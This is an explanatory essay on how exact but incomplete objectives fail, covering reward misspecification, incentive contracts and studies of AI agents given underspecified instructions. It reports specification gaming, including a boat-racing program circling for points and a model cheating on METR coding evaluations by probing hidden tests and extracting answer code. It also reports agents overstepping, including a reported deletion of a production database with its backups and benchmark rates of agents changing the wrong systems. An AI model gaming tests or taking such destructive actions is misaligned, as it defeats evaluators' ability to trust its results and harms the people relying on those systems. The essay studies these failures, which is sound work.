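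The method also assumes that Clara has a weight and that her friend just doesn't know it. If she has never settled how much a short commute is worth in rent, he can still do the same arithmetic, with w covering all the weights she wouldn't rule out. A "no" to the first question then leaves B and C unranked, and both are unbeaten. Clara wouldn't later discover any regret from choosing C, because she has no true weight by which C could fall short. The 0.1 is only how far C could fall short by a weight she might yet adopt. If she can't answer even the first question, B is a sensible flat to book, since it will never look very bad to her whichever way she eventually leans.

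## Exact scores that leave out part of what was wanted

In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the points would reflect the goal of finishing, so they trained the program to get as many points as it could.

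The program ended up in a lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and hit the same three targets over and over, just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

The score was exact, since anyone could check the points. "Finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others" is vague, but a program that followed it even roughly would have finished the race. Clara's friend ran a similar risk when he scored flats only on commute and rent. If she also cared about noise, the flat with the highest total could have been one above a nightclub.

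### Ten units of effort

Suppose a courier has ten units of effort to divide between speed, x, and safety, y, and his work is worth √x + √y to his firm, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less than the unit before. The firm can give him an exact score that counts only speed, or tell him to look after both.

| Instruction | Speed | Safety | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that counts only speed | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
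| "Look after both", read as 9 and 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| "Look after both", read as 7 and 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Best possible split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

Any reading of "look after both" that has the courier give some effort to each gives the firm more value than the score does, because the square of the value is 10 + 2√(xy), which is more than 10 whenever both get some effort.

An exact score might make him work harder. But if he put in only five units of effort when told to "look after both", and split them evenly, the firm would still get 3.16, as much as it gets from ten units spent on speed. The score would have to double his effort to make up for leaving out safety, and output rose by only around 9% in the goal-setting experiments.

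The result depends on how much safety matters. If safety were worth only a tenth as much, making the value √x + 0.1√y, the speed score would still give 3.16, while a split of 7 and 3 would give only 2.82. So an exact score that leaves out something trivial can do better than a vague instruction that draws attention to it.

### Scores that help at first

A score that leaves something out can do good for a while. Suppose the courier now spends 2 units on speed and 8 on safety, which is worth 4.24. If the firm starts to score his speed, he shifts effort towards it, and the value rises to 4.47 when he reaches 5 and 5. As he keeps shifting effort, the value falls back to 4.24 at 8 and 2, then to 3.16 at 10 and 0. A manager who checked only the early results would conclude that the score was working.

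Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general theorem about this pattern. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited. She gives a robot an exact score that covers only some of the features. The robot keeps raising the score as far as it will go, and she has no control over how. They show that she eventually ends up worse off than any level she cares to name, whichever features she put in the score, as long as two conditions hold:

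- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for her. This tends to be true when every feature has strongly diminishing returns.
- At least one of the features she left out can get bad enough.

The proof starts from the highest-scoring state of the world that she would find tolerable. From there, the robot can raise the score further by taking a little more from a feature missing from the score and putting it into a scored one. The new state scores higher than any tolerable state, so it must be intolerable. The same reasoning works for any standard of "tolerable", however low.

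The courier's firm avoids the worst of this because the second condition doesn't hold. In the example, zero effort on safety counts as zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. The loss would be greater if neglected brakes could kill someone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of only revenue and engagement pushes each of them to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. Revenue is much easier to measure than well-being, so designers are likely to include revenue and leave out well-being.

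### Changing the score along the way

The theorem assumes that the robot goes on forever with a score that never changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look at what happens without those assumptions. One possibility is a robot that leaves every unmentioned feature unchanged. Suppose the courier starts with 4 units on speed, 4 on safety and 2 to spare, and may not change the amount spent on safety. If his score counts only speed, he puts the 2 spare units into speed, and the result of 6 and 4 is worth 4.45. Any gain in the score is then a real gain. But the robot has to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.

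The person's other option is to update the score at regular intervals. Each time, she looks at the state of the world and scores the features where a little more would do her the most good. The courier's firm would reward speed when he spends 2 units on speed and 8 on safety, and switch to rewarding safety once speed had passed 5. If he reached 6 on speed and 4 on safety before anyone checked, the firm would still have 4.45.

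Updating the score guarantees an improvement only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from the features left out of the score only what it puts into the scored ones. If it could destroy an unlimited amount of safety for a tiny gain in speed, the most cautious policy would be to switch it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and must not stop her from changing the score.

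Every score she gives it is exact but incomplete, and the arrangement still works. At each check she only has to judge what matters most at that point. This is much easier than writing down everything she cares about, just as Clara could say whether commute mattered more than rent without knowing her exact weights.

### Paying for what a test can measure

Employers faced this problem long before robot designers did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to focus on the basic skills tested. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography classes answers to the state's tests to improve her own rating.

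In their model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which isn't measured. More effort on one makes effort on the other harder for her. Ignoring risk, the best bonus for basic skills equals the value of a little more of them minus the value of the other teaching they displace. Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth €20 to the school and displaces half an hour of other teaching, which is worth €30 an hour. The best bonus for that hour is €20 − €15 = €5. If it displaced a whole hour, the result would be −€10, and the school should pay no bonus.

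The bonus should be smaller still if test scores depend partly on luck and teachers dislike uncertain pay. It should be larger if the two kinds of teaching help each other, so that a class that reads well is easier to teach to think. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that an employer should weaken the incentive for one task when another task that competes for the worker's attention is hard to measure.

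Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays can badly disrupt a household and commercial construction contracts often include such rewards. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, but a homeowner can't easily measure attention to detail or helpful advice, and a builder with a bonus for speed would stop providing them. They prove that if the job is worthless without this unmeasured care, a fixed fee is better than any bonus for speed.

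The proof assumes that the builder gets some satisfaction from work and will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, dividing his time as the owner asks. The result would not hold for a builder who does nothing without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would cancel any deadline.

They suggest that employers can sometimes give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for everything else, and pay a bonus only to the first. The courier's firm can't divide the work this way, because the same driver has to be both fast and safe.

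### "With all due speed"

The homeowner knows what she can't measure, but people also leave things out because they never thought of them. Lipman suggests contracts use vague terms such as "with all due speed" for that reason. A haulier who has promised delivery within 24 hours has a reason to drive through a flood, while one who has promised all due speed can wait for the water to go down. The parties hope the right meaning will be clear enough when the time comes. Lipman thinks economists still have no plausible model of unforeseen events, so this explanation rests mostly on intuition.

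In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, the law professors Scott and Triantis (2006) compare exact and vague contract terms much as Kaplow compared rules and standards. If a contract calls for a widget weighing ten pounds, a court only has to establish the weight. If it calls for a widget of "merchantable" quality, the court first has to decide which facts about the widget matter. That costs more, but only if a dispute arises and isn't settled, and by then the court also knows how events turned out. Scott and Triantis therefore expect exact terms where a measure will stay accurate whatever happens, and vague ones where the right measure depends on events. In a model by the economist Toru Suzuki, imprecise contracts persist even when writing costs almost nothing, so savings on drafting may not fully explain why contracts are imprecise.

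Exact contracts leave things out too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. It looks complete, but it leaves out that the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas and that neither side means to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop. They argue that designers of AI systems leave gaps in objectives for many of the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, writing down what they do think of takes effort, and they don't know how to measure some of what they want.

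Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the main difference between a reward and a contract is how unstated terms are filled in. Suppose a robot gets a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed, and under law and custom, avoiding such damage is part of the agreement. The phrase "appropriate care" works in a contract because both sides can roughly predict what other people would call careless.

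A rule against breaking things would not replace this knowledge. The boxes might hold equipment that injured people need urgently, in which case nobody would care about a vase, or the vase might be sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need to learn to predict what a community would judge wrong. They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to self-driving cars. Designers can more easily reward a car for arriving quickly without crashing than for making room for other drivers, so it may be best to reward speed only weakly.

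### Eleven hours or 270

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they can understand much more from "be careful" than the boat program could. They can still pass a test in a way that defeats its purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses such results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

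GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as trying to do better by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

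| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. For example, discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative about the model's limits. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

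Each task has an exact criterion, but the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. To choose between the estimates, METR has to say what the tests were for and what counts as solving a task "within the expected evaluation constraints", which isn't an exact phrase. Montana's drivers similarly have a posted speed limit and a vaguer underlying duty.

### Would a fuller score have helped?

Someone who prefers exact instructions can reply that these scores failed because they left something out, not because they were exact, and that the remedy is to add what was missing. The courier example supports this. If his firm scores him on √x + √y, he will choose 5 and 5, which is at least as good as what he would choose under any reading of "look after both". A vague request can also leave out safety. "Get there as fast as you can" would lead him to choose 10 and 0, just as the speed score did.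 "Look after both" did well because it mentioned safety, and its lack of a sharp boundary did not help.

Adding the missing part to the score isn't always enough. Suppose the firm scores the courier on x + y. The score now includes both things he should care about, but every split of ten units earns 10, so it gives him no guidance. If the firm values speed even 1% more and scores him on 1.01x + y, he earns most by putting everything into speed, and the firm is back at 3.16. By contrast, if the score is 3√x + √y, which gives speed three times its proper weight, he chooses 9 and 1, worth 4.00 to the firm. The firm can get the weights badly wrong as long as the score reflects how much it loses when either one is neglected completely.

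A score can also go wrong by including too much. The Google-owned AI company DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's points as a reward given along the way to make learning easier, and such rewards can change which behaviour is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means to the goal can do this. Suppose a program earns 1,000 points for reaching the real goal but then needs 100 steps before it can earn them again, so it averages 10 points per step. If the designers also give it 50 points for each step it spends at a useful halfway point, it scores highest by staying there and never reaching the goal. This example is deliberately simple, but the boat in the lagoon behaved in much the same way.

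According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, if a program can mix its behaviours at random in any proportions, any score can rank a worse behaviour above a better one unless it is equivalent to the true goal or rates every behaviour the same. Suppose a team values third, second and first place in a race at 0, 1 and 2, and scores them at 0, 1.5 and 2. The score ranks the places correctly. But a cautious driver who always comes second earns 1.5, while a risky driver who wins 60% of the time and otherwise comes third averages 1.2. The cautious driver gets the higher score, even though the team values that driver at 1 and the risky one at 1.2. When the program has only a limited list of behaviours to choose from, there are simplified scores that avoid this problem.

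A large bonus for finishing would not be enough to fix the boat's score if the program could finish at any time, because it could circle the lagoon for hours and then collect the bonus. The researchers would also have to subtract more points each second than the boat earns by circling. The score would then reward finishing quickly, but it still wouldn't discourage crashing into other boats.

In 2016, OpenAI suggested relying more on people's judgment than on a longer list of points. The program could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. Or people could rate its runs, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to keep it out of the lagoon. The program could also learn from many other games what players usually want. OpenAI noted that this could go wrong too, because a program trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat it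 as a minor fault where the consequences are much worse.

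## AI research assistants given questions with details missing

Unlike the boat-racing program, a language model can fill in some of the details a request leaves out. The person making the request still has to decide which details to include.

Deciding how precise to make a question is hardest for people who don't know their subject well, and they have reason to use deep research agents. These are programs, built on language models, that search in many steps, read what they find and write a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse the reports get when a question lacks a detail.

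### What the first question left out

For two weeks, three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu. If a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the question and submitted it as a new request, because the agent couldn't hold a conversation. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final one contained information that was missing from the first:

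- 45% of the 176 first questions lacked scope, such as the period, place or population.
- 37% lacked terminology, such as the technical name for what the researcher meant.
- 33% lacked preferences, such as criteria for a comparison or the form of the answer.

About a fifth lacked more than one of these. The researchers shared only the questions that had failed the first time, so the figures don't show how often people's questions are incomplete.

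Leaving out scope or a technical name makes a question more general without making it vaguer, so the study measures the value of information rather than of sharp boundaries.

### Scores after a detail goes missing

To test how missing details affect the answers, Wen and colleagues took three existing collections of research questions that come with marking schemes or model answers. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the questions to leave out the preferences, scope or technical terms, and then all three at once. Three agents answered both the complete and the incomplete versions. Two of them, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR, are compact models trained for deep research. The third was GPT-5.4, a general model with the same search tools as DR Tulu.

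Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then scored every answer from 0 to 1 against the complete question. The table shows the average of the three agents' scores.

| Collection | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | No technical terms | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

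Removing all the details lowered every agent's score on every collection, by between 26% and 65%. Removing only the scope, or only the technical terms, caused a statistically significant drop in seven of the nine combinations of agent and collection. Removing only the preferences did so in four of the nine, and two of those drops were smaller than 0.02. The larger drop on ResearchQA is hard to interpret because only 27 of its 500 questions had a preference to remove, while 0.75 seems to be the average for the whole collection.

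Preferences may matter more to people than these scores suggest. The scores measured what an answer covered, and the three researchers cared enough about preferences to add them to a third of their questions.

The omissions were also artificial. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to pick which of two incomplete questions a person had written, it was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, not much better than guessing. This is some evidence that the rewrites were realistic, though GPT-4o may just be bad at this task.

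Another weakness is that a model marked the answers. In a test described in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), models had to follow ten instructions at once. A model judge passed 66% of the answers, while a program that checked them mechanically passed 21%. Wen and colleagues used the same judge for both versions, so a lenient judge would distort their comparison less than the scores themselves, which may be too high.

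Results also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. One question asked about the benefits and risks of inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the question left out the surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another asked how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap prey. When "a fungus" replaced the name, DR Tulu also discussed structures in mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

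Other omissions did not lower the score. One question was about how methotrexate works in "moderate-to-severe" atopic dermatitis, a skin disease. DR Tulu got full marks with and without that phrase, because it cited evidence from moderate and severe cases anyway. Another asked how sodium hydroxide improves zeolite, a mineral, for purifying biogas. When the question mentioned only "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolite, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. In these two cases, unlike the tranexamic acid one, the agent's default answer was close to the one wanted.

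### Well-cited answers to a different question

Checking the citations would not have revealed these failures. Wen and colleagues measured the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them. When the questions lacked all three kinds of detail, that share went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents filled the gaps from what they had learned in training. When details were missing, the agents changed direction more often between searches and narrowed a search less often. They found more new documents but didn't take more of their later search terms from those documents. A growing share of the search terms came from outside the question, the earlier searches and the documents.

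This shift is partly automatic, because a question with fewer details gives the agents fewer words to reuse. They could have taken the missing words from the documents they read, but mostly didn't.

### Answering instead of asking

An agent that can't fill in a missing detail could ask the user. Wen and colleagues didn't tell the agents that questions might be incomplete, and they sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user a question, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the gap.

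When a question lacked all three kinds of detail, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the collection. The other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. In 48% to 93% of runs, the agent gave no sign that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues couldn't test commercial deep research products that hide their search steps, and these may ask more often.

In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more marks than runs in which it noticed no missing details, but this doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps an agent notices may be the serious ones, while those it misses are small enough to fill with a plausible guess. Stating an assumption also helps the reader in a way the marks don't measure. Someone who asked about tonsil surgery and reads "assuming you mean patients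 who cough up blood" knows at once that the report is about the wrong patients.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models rarely ask for clarification on simple factual questions. They tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous in a broad sense that includes missing details. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the models each identified between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions, and seven did so on fewer than 1%.

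Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but don't show it, though their figures suggest that the models are worse at recognizing ambiguity than this implies. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, the figures were 70% and 68%, so it barely distinguished between the two. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would also ask people whose questions were already clear.

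When the models did recognise an ambiguity, they also explained it differently from people. They too often attributed it to several people or things sharing a name, and much too rarely to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. Missing scope was one of the more damaging omissions for the research agents.

Giving the models relevant documents made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, went from asking about 4.9% of ambiguous questions to 2.4%. Research agents gather documents all the time, so they may be especially unlikely to ask for missing details.

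Su and Cardie blame training that rewards direct answers for models' failure to ask about missing details. An earlier paper, *CLAM* (2022), noted that models could detect ambiguous questions but didn't normally ask about them, and suggested that this might be because their training data contained few conversations in which anyone asked for clarification. Su and Cardie mostly tested models from 2023 to 2025. GPT-5.4 asked more often in the newer study, which may mean that models are starting to ask more, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

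People don't always ask about missing details either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looks at conversations in which one person tells another what to build. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous phrases. One of them acted on the phrase "the same thing" without checking what it meant, then found that much of the work had to be mirrored. Guessing is reasonable when a mistake is easy to correct, but not when an agent is changing a system that other people rely on.

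### Requirements that models meet without instructions

If an assistant seldom asks about missing details, it matters how often it guesses them correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this for prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for an application such as a travel adviser. They wrote 20 requirements each for giving travel advice, describing products and explaining computer code. Each prompt stated ten of its task's 20 requirements, and they checked how well three models met all 20.

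Models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the prompt didn't state it. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 71% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 23% for conditional requirements (those that apply in some situations), such as warning a traveller about the weather during her trip.

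Developers tended to write down the wrong requirements. Without any instruction, models met 65% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from real prompts. Only 14% of those requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole set. The traveller made a similar mistake when she specified "cheap", which a friend might have assumed, but forgot to mention her wheelchair, which made her different from other guests.

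A model that guesses an unstated requirement correctly may also stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Someone who wants a single answer can read it and try again, but a developer whose application answers thousands of customers may not notice the change until customers complain.

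These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025 and only 60 requirements. Newer models probably guess better, since the most capable of the three already guessed more of the requirements than the weakest. Their guesses could still change from one version to the next, because the defaults would depend on how a company trained each version.

### The cost of listing everything

A developer could try to avoid the problem by stating every requirement, but models tend to meet a smaller share of requirements when a prompt contains many. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated only one. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3, a smaller model, met 79.7%. Some of the requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim without using formatting. Models met others less often for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-4o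 was 81 percentage points less likely to use analogies and examples when this was one request among many.

Even a small failure rate matters if every instruction counts. If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all ten of ten instructions about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and all 20 of 20 only about 36% of the time.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 instructions that a program could check, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Once there were seven instructions, GPT-5.5, the strongest model, followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so choosing instructions that go well together wouldn't help much. Letting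 the models correct their own answers delayed the decline by only one or two instructions. In the tests for *ComplexIF* (2026), models did slightly better than independence predicts, by 3 points with two instructions and 6 points with three, because failures clustered in tasks that were hard in every respect.

Real instructions often apply to just one part of a document. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) gave models an outline with instructions attached to parts of it, such as writing the section on the history of the ice hockey championships in German. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on a scale that gives credit for each instruction followed. Adding instructions to other sections barely affected the strongest models. But when instructions applied to the whole document, no model scored above 0.85, even though there were far fewer instructions.

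The number of instructions a model can handle is also rising quickly. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. A 2026 blog post by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reported a large improvement on the same test (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). But including a given word is one of the easiest instructions to follow. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely.

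Rearranging a long list of rules doesn't solve the problem either. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the format and position of lists of 10 to 160 rules. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every answer from all five models broke at least one rule, whatever the list's format or position.

### Which details to state

Yang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of when a requirement is worth stating. When the number of stated requirements rose from one to 19, GPT-4o's success rate on each fell by about 14 points, or nearly 0.8 points per added requirement. Adding an eleventh requirement to a prompt would therefore lower success on the other ten by about 8 points in total. If all 11 matter equally, the eleventh is worth stating if that makes the model more than 8 points likelier to meet it. Stating a requirement raised success by 22.6 points on average, so most requirements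 are worth stating by this estimate. A requirement the model already meets 98% of the time is not, because stating it can add at most 2 points.

Yang and colleagues also had a program search for the best selection of requirements to include in prompts for Llama 3.3. The program dropped about half of them, and the shorter prompts scored 3.8 points higher on average, even though the scores still counted the dropped requirements. About three-quarters of the gain came from the product description task, and the shorter prompts did only slightly better on the other two tasks.

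The importance of a detail can outweigh these averages. Step-free access matters more to the traveller than ten remarks about the tone of the reply, so she should mention it even if her assistant would probably check. She can usually leave out anything an assistant would do for nearly everyone, and any layout choice she can easily change afterwards. She should state whatever makes her case different from the usual one, which in a research question is often the place, the period or the group of people.

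Technical terms are harder to supply because newcomers to a subject may not know them. Wen and colleagues see this as a basic problem with current agents, since people may need to know a field before an agent can help them with it. But a plain description can partly replace a name. The question about the unnamed fungus already included the term "trapping nets". If it had added that the nets catch worms, DR Tulu would have had less reason to discuss mushrooms.

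## AI agents changing live systems on incomplete instructions

An agent that can run commands on a company's servers can do far more harm by misreading a request than a research agent, whose mistake wastes its reader's time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported incident that year at PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The user meant it to stay there, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the production database, the one in real use, along with its backups.

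Ji and colleagues measured how often agents overstep when an instruction leaves part of the job unstated. The tasks were routine software and server work, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert.

### "The old one"

They based 69 tasks on documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. For each task they wrote one complete instruction, then derived 31 other versions by varying three things:

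- **Intent:** how clearly the instruction states the action and the system it applies to, on four levels.
- **Target:** whether it names a single object or uses a phrase like "the old one" that fits several, also on four levels.
- **Reach:** whether the action falls on a contained system or on a shared, live one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

Each task has 32 versions, which makes 2,208 instructions in all. The system, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across versions, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording. "The old one" is ambiguous in the same way as "the station" in a town with two stations. The agent needs to know which object the user means, and a more precise definition of "old" would help only if it left one candidate.

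Ji and colleagues tested three programs that let a language model run commands: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and OpenCode, run with three companies' models. The agents worked in sealed copies of the systems and did not have to ask for confirmation before each action. A program then compared the state of the system before and after the run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by using a command that also deleted neighbouring files.

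| Program and model | Did only what the user wanted | Overstepped | Asked a question | Stopped after an analysis, plan or dry run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 10.4% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 18.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 25.7% |
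| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

The few remaining runs ended in a refusal or fit none of these groups. Agents overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they changed something.

These figures don't predict how often agents go wrong at work, because nearly all the instructions were deliberately incomplete and the agents had no colleagues or company habits to learn from. The scoring also accepted only one action per task, so it may have penalised a few defensible choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and stronger ones may guess better or ask for clarification more often.

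When the instruction fully named the target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. When the target was least certain, only 8.6% were, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Unclear intent reduced safe successes less, from 50.9% to 29.4%, since an agent that knows which branch is meant can often work out what to do with it.

How much harm the agents could do had little effect on whether they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared, live ones. They also did more than the task required in 77% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks and 60% on deployment and traffic control tasks, compared with 14% to 38% on other kinds of task. Ji and colleagues explain that changing a shared control, such as traffic-routing rules, affects more than the object the user named.

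### A question or a silent stop

Agents refused in at most 2.5% of runs. When an agent stopped, it usually asked a question or ended with an analysis, a plan or a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing). Ji and colleagues call stopping without a question a silent failure, because the agent has neither done the task nor queried it.

When an agent stopped, whether it asked a question depended partly on the model and the program it ran in. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both programs, and DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it, but they didn't test this.

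How often agents asked the user also depended on what was unclear. They asked more as the target became less certain, but as intent became less clear, the share of runs in which Claude Code asked rose from 30% to 34% to 63% and then fell to 50%. Ji and colleagues argue that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, whereas with a vague intention it has nothing definite to ask about.

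Agents may be able to handle incomplete instructions better than they do now. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) give the example of an agent that is told to "handle" a request and pays overdue tickets. The user might have wanted it to pay, refuse, or just pass on the request. They say the agent should show the pending requests and ask how to handle them, a question the user could answer.

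"Silent failure" is also a harsh name for a dry run that lists the files an agent would delete, since the user can read the list and approve it. Stopping there is a failure if the user thinks the job is finished, or comes back hours later to find the agent waiting for an approval it never requested.

### When a question is worth its cost

Software designers worked on when a system should act and when it should ask long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses the example of LookOut, a system for scheduling meetings. Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, presents Horvitz's analysis as a choice between acting, asking and waiting, separated by two threshold probabilities.

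Suppose a scheduling program finds a message that may be about a meeting, and q is the chance that the user wants the meeting in the calendar. The user loses 10 minutes to an unwanted entry, 4 to a missing one, and 1 to a question. The average loss is then 10(1 − q) minutes if the program adds the entry, 4q if it waits, and 1 if it asks. Waiting loses the least time when q is below 25%, asking when q is between 25% and 90%, and adding the entry when q is above 90%. If a question took 3 minutes, asking would never lose the least time.

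Someone who gives an agent an instruction plainly wants something done, so waiting drops out and the rule becomes simpler:

1. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, and L the cost if it is wrong.
2. Acting on the guess then costs (1 − p) × L on average.
3. Asking costs c, and suppose for now that the answer removes all doubt.
4. The agent should therefore ask when (1 − p) × L is greater than c.

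Say a question takes up 2 minutes of the user's time. An agent that is 90% sure which draft to rename should go ahead if a mistake takes 5 minutes to fix, because guessing loses the user half a minute on average. An agent that is 99% sure which database to delete should ask if a mistake would lose the user 10 hours, because guessing loses 6 minutes on average. Its greater confidence doesn't make up for the higher stakes. The first agent needs to be only 60% sure to act, and the second needs to be more than 99.6% sure.

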